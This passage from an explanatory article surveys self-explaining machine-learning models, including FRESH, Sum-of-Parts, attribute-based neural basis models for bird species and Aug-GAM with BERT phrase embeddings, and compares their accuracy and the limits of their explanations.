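| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The loss is largest for single sentences, which average 17 words, so FRESH keeps only three or four. Long documents are more repetitive, and a short passage is often enough to make the prediction.

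This redundancy also makes it hard to judge how good the snippets are. People who read only FRESH's continuous passages from film reviews identified the sentiment correctly 92% of the time, compared with 84% for random passages of the same length and 99% for passages chosen by people. On reading comprehension, the figures were 69% for FRESH, 65% for random passages and 87% for passages chosen by people.

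### Learning the groups

Sum-of-Parts, the model that You and colleagues propose, learns several groups for each input and adds up their contributions. It builds on a backbone, an existing network that already performs the task. The 2025 version makes a prediction as follows:

1. Divide the input into small units. A photograph becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a text becomes words or parts of words.
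2. Use a group generator to score how relevant the units are to one another. For each group, keep the 20% of units with the highest scores. The experiments use 20 groups, which may overlap.
3. For each group, blank out everything else and run the backbone on what remains. This gives the group's own score for every class.
4. Use a group selector to give each group a weight. The weights add up to 1, and many can be exactly zero.
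5. Multiply each group's scores by its weight and add up the results.

The zero weights come from a function called sparsemax. Suppose the selector's raw values for three groups are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. The more common softmax function would give weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the first two groups score 5 and 2 for "beagle", the final score is 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 2 = 3.8, and the third group has no influence.

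Training changes the generator and selector but leaves the backbone frozen. Because the 20% cut-off has no slope for gradient descent to follow, training also multiplies each group's output by a number that depends on how much more attention the generator gives to units inside the group than to those outside it. If a group improves the prediction, gradient descent strengthens the attention to its units.

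The main test used ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet in which the objects have been outlined.

| Model | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Backbone, using the whole image | 9.7% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% |
| BagNet | 50.1% |
| FRESH, adapted to images | 53.7% |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the self-attributing models, but its error was still almost three times that of its own backbone. The comparison also gives Sum-of-Parts an advantage over BagNet and FRESH. BagNet uses an older type of network. FRESH's inventors trained a new classifier, whereas You and colleagues passed the selected patches to the unchanged backbone, which had been trained on complete photographs.

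The 2023 version lost much less accuracy, scoring 88.8% on ImageNet compared with 91.6% for the backbone. Its groups could include a unit partially, by dimming it instead of blanking it out. You et al. later noted that such partial groups leak information from features that appear to be nearly absent. The stricter groups probably explain much of the extra loss in accuracy, although the two versions may also have used different test images.

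Accuracy improved with more groups but levelled off at five. Using two groups instead of five raised the error rate by six percentage points. With 20 groups, every prediction requires 20 runs of the backbone.

On reading comprehension, Sum-of-Parts and a model that used a single group chosen by a post-hoc method called RISE both had an error rate of 36.6%, compared with 38.6% for FRESH. This difference is no larger than the variation between test samples, so there is little sign that learning several groups helped on this task.

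### Can the choice of group give away the answer?

The group generator processes the whole input before it selects anything, so its selection could encode the answer. For example, it could keep only the word "the" from every positive review and only "a" from every negative one. A classifier could then be right every time. The explanation would show exactly which words the classifier used, but not why the review was positive.

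You et al. tested for this by training other models to guess the class of a photograph from the outlines of its groups, without the pixels inside them. A convolutional network, a common type of image network, got 0.10% right with groups from Sum-of-Parts, no better than chance, and 13.4% with groups from another method, FullGrad. A simple linear model got 2.62% right with the Sum-of-Parts groups, well above chance, so the outlines contain some information about the class, but far too little to account for the accuracy of Sum-of-Parts.

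The groups also matched real objects better than those of the other methods. Their average overlap with the outlined objects was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.46 for FRESH and 0.31 for BagNet. But when people saw the groups for four possible classes and guessed which class the model had predicted, no method was clearly better.

### Groups in maps of the universe

You et al. also worked with cosmologists on simulated maps of how matter is distributed across the sky. A neural network used these maps to estimate two properties of the universe: the average density of matter and how unevenly it is spread. Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the methods they compared. Many of its groups corresponded to voids, which are large regions with little matter, or to clusters, which are small and very dense.

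Voids had an average weight of 50.7% in the density estimates and 41.5% in the unevenness estimates, compared with 34.0% and 28.5% for clusters. Earlier work had also found that voids were the most important structures in maps with little noise.

The weights are exact for this model, but they are weaker evidence about which structures are most informative. Voids cover much more of the sky than clusters, and You and colleagues ask whether it is surprising that they work better. The definitions also matter, because a group counted as a void if more than 60% of its pixels were below average density, but as a cluster if just 1.5% of its pixels were far above average. The maps also lacked the noise and measurement errors of real observations.

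### What remains hidden inside a group

A grouped explanation is exact only at the level of the group. In Sum-of-Parts, a group of about 39 patches passes through a large neural network that can combine them in any way. If the group contains both a dog and some grass, a reader cannot tell from its weight and score which of the two mattered. Jain and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for FRESH. They know which words the classifier received, but not why the first stage chose them or how the classifier used them.

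Sum-of-Parts and FRESH also have no equivalent of a GAM's curves. They form new groups for each input, so a reader cannot inspect the whole model before using it. In the pneumonia model, a doctor could find the asthma term, see its effect on every patient and delete it. With Sum-of-Parts, a similar error would be spread across thousands of groups, and correcting it would probably require retraining.

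The groups can still help people look for errors. You et al. found that objects made up 64.9% of the groups behind correct predictions and 57.3% of those behind incorrect ones. This suggests that the model is somewhat more reliable when it uses the object instead of the background, but the difference is too small to identify individual mistakes.

### Making the features meaningful first

Another approach is to turn the pixels or words into meaningful features and then fit an ordinary additive model. Radenovic and colleagues did this with photographs of birds. They trained simple classifiers, on top of an existing image network, to detect 278 attributes such as orange legs, striped wings or a needle-shaped beak. For each photograph, they recorded each attribute's highest score anywhere in the image. These 278 scores became the features of a neural basis model that identified the species.

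| Model, using the same 278 attributes | 200 species | 1,486 species |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 74.5% | 39.3% |
| Neural basis model | 76.8% | 42.3% |
| Neural basis model with pairs | 77.7% | 46.8% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 76.8% | 45.8% |

With features like these, the additive form lost little or no accuracy. A beak detector has already combined thousands of pixels, so the additive model no longer needs to represent their interactions. However, the unrestricted network in this comparison also received only the 278 scores, so the table doesn't show how much information was lost by reducing the photographs to attributes. No model in the table could distinguish two species that differ only in a marking that is not on the list.

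The curves of such a model are exact, but they describe only the detectors' scores. If the detector for striped wings actually responds to branches in the background, the curve will look sensible but be misleading. People also had to label the parts of thousands of birds to train these detectors.

*Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) uses short phrases as features for text, so that "not good" can have its own effect. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and in one financial news dataset, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data appeared only once. A model that learned a separate number for each phrase would mostly fit noise.

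Their method, Aug-GAM, which they first published as *Emb-GAM*, avoids this by using a language model during training:

1. Feed each phrase separately through BERT, an older language model that the researchers first trained further on the task. BERT turns the phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Add up the embeddings of all the phrases in a text.
3. Fit a linear model to these sums, which gives one weight for each position in the embedding.
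4. Multiply each phrase's embedding by these weights, position by position, and add up the results. This gives a single number for the phrase.

The finished model is a dictionary that gives each phrase a number. To classify a text, a program looks up the numbers for its phrases and adds them, without using BERT. Phrases with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so they get similar numbers even if one is rare. The method can also calculate a number for a phrase that never appeared in the training data.

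| Model (accuracy) | Financial news | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Film reviews (SST2) | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate number for each phrase | 85.0% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 89.0% |
| BERT embeddings of single words | 86.4% | 76.8% | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Aug-GAM | 92.8% | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| BERT reading the whole text | 98.0% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Using phrases instead of single words improved accuracy by two to six percentage points. BERT was still four to six points more accurate when it read the whole text, probably in part because it could connect words that were far apart. A phrase of three or four words cannot capture the contrast in a review that praises the actors at length and then calls the film a waste of their talent.

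The journal version, *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, renames the method Aug-Linear and calls it a generalised linear model, which is more accurate because each phrase has a single coefficient instead of a curve. Each coefficient is easy to read, but nobody could review them all, since the tweets alone contain 201,404 different three-word phrases.

Singh and colleagues also tried using Aug-GAM only for the texts it was most confident about and leaving the rest to BERT. When Aug-GAM handled half of the texts, average accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone. However, BERT's predictions for the other half, which included the hardest cases, had no exact explanation.
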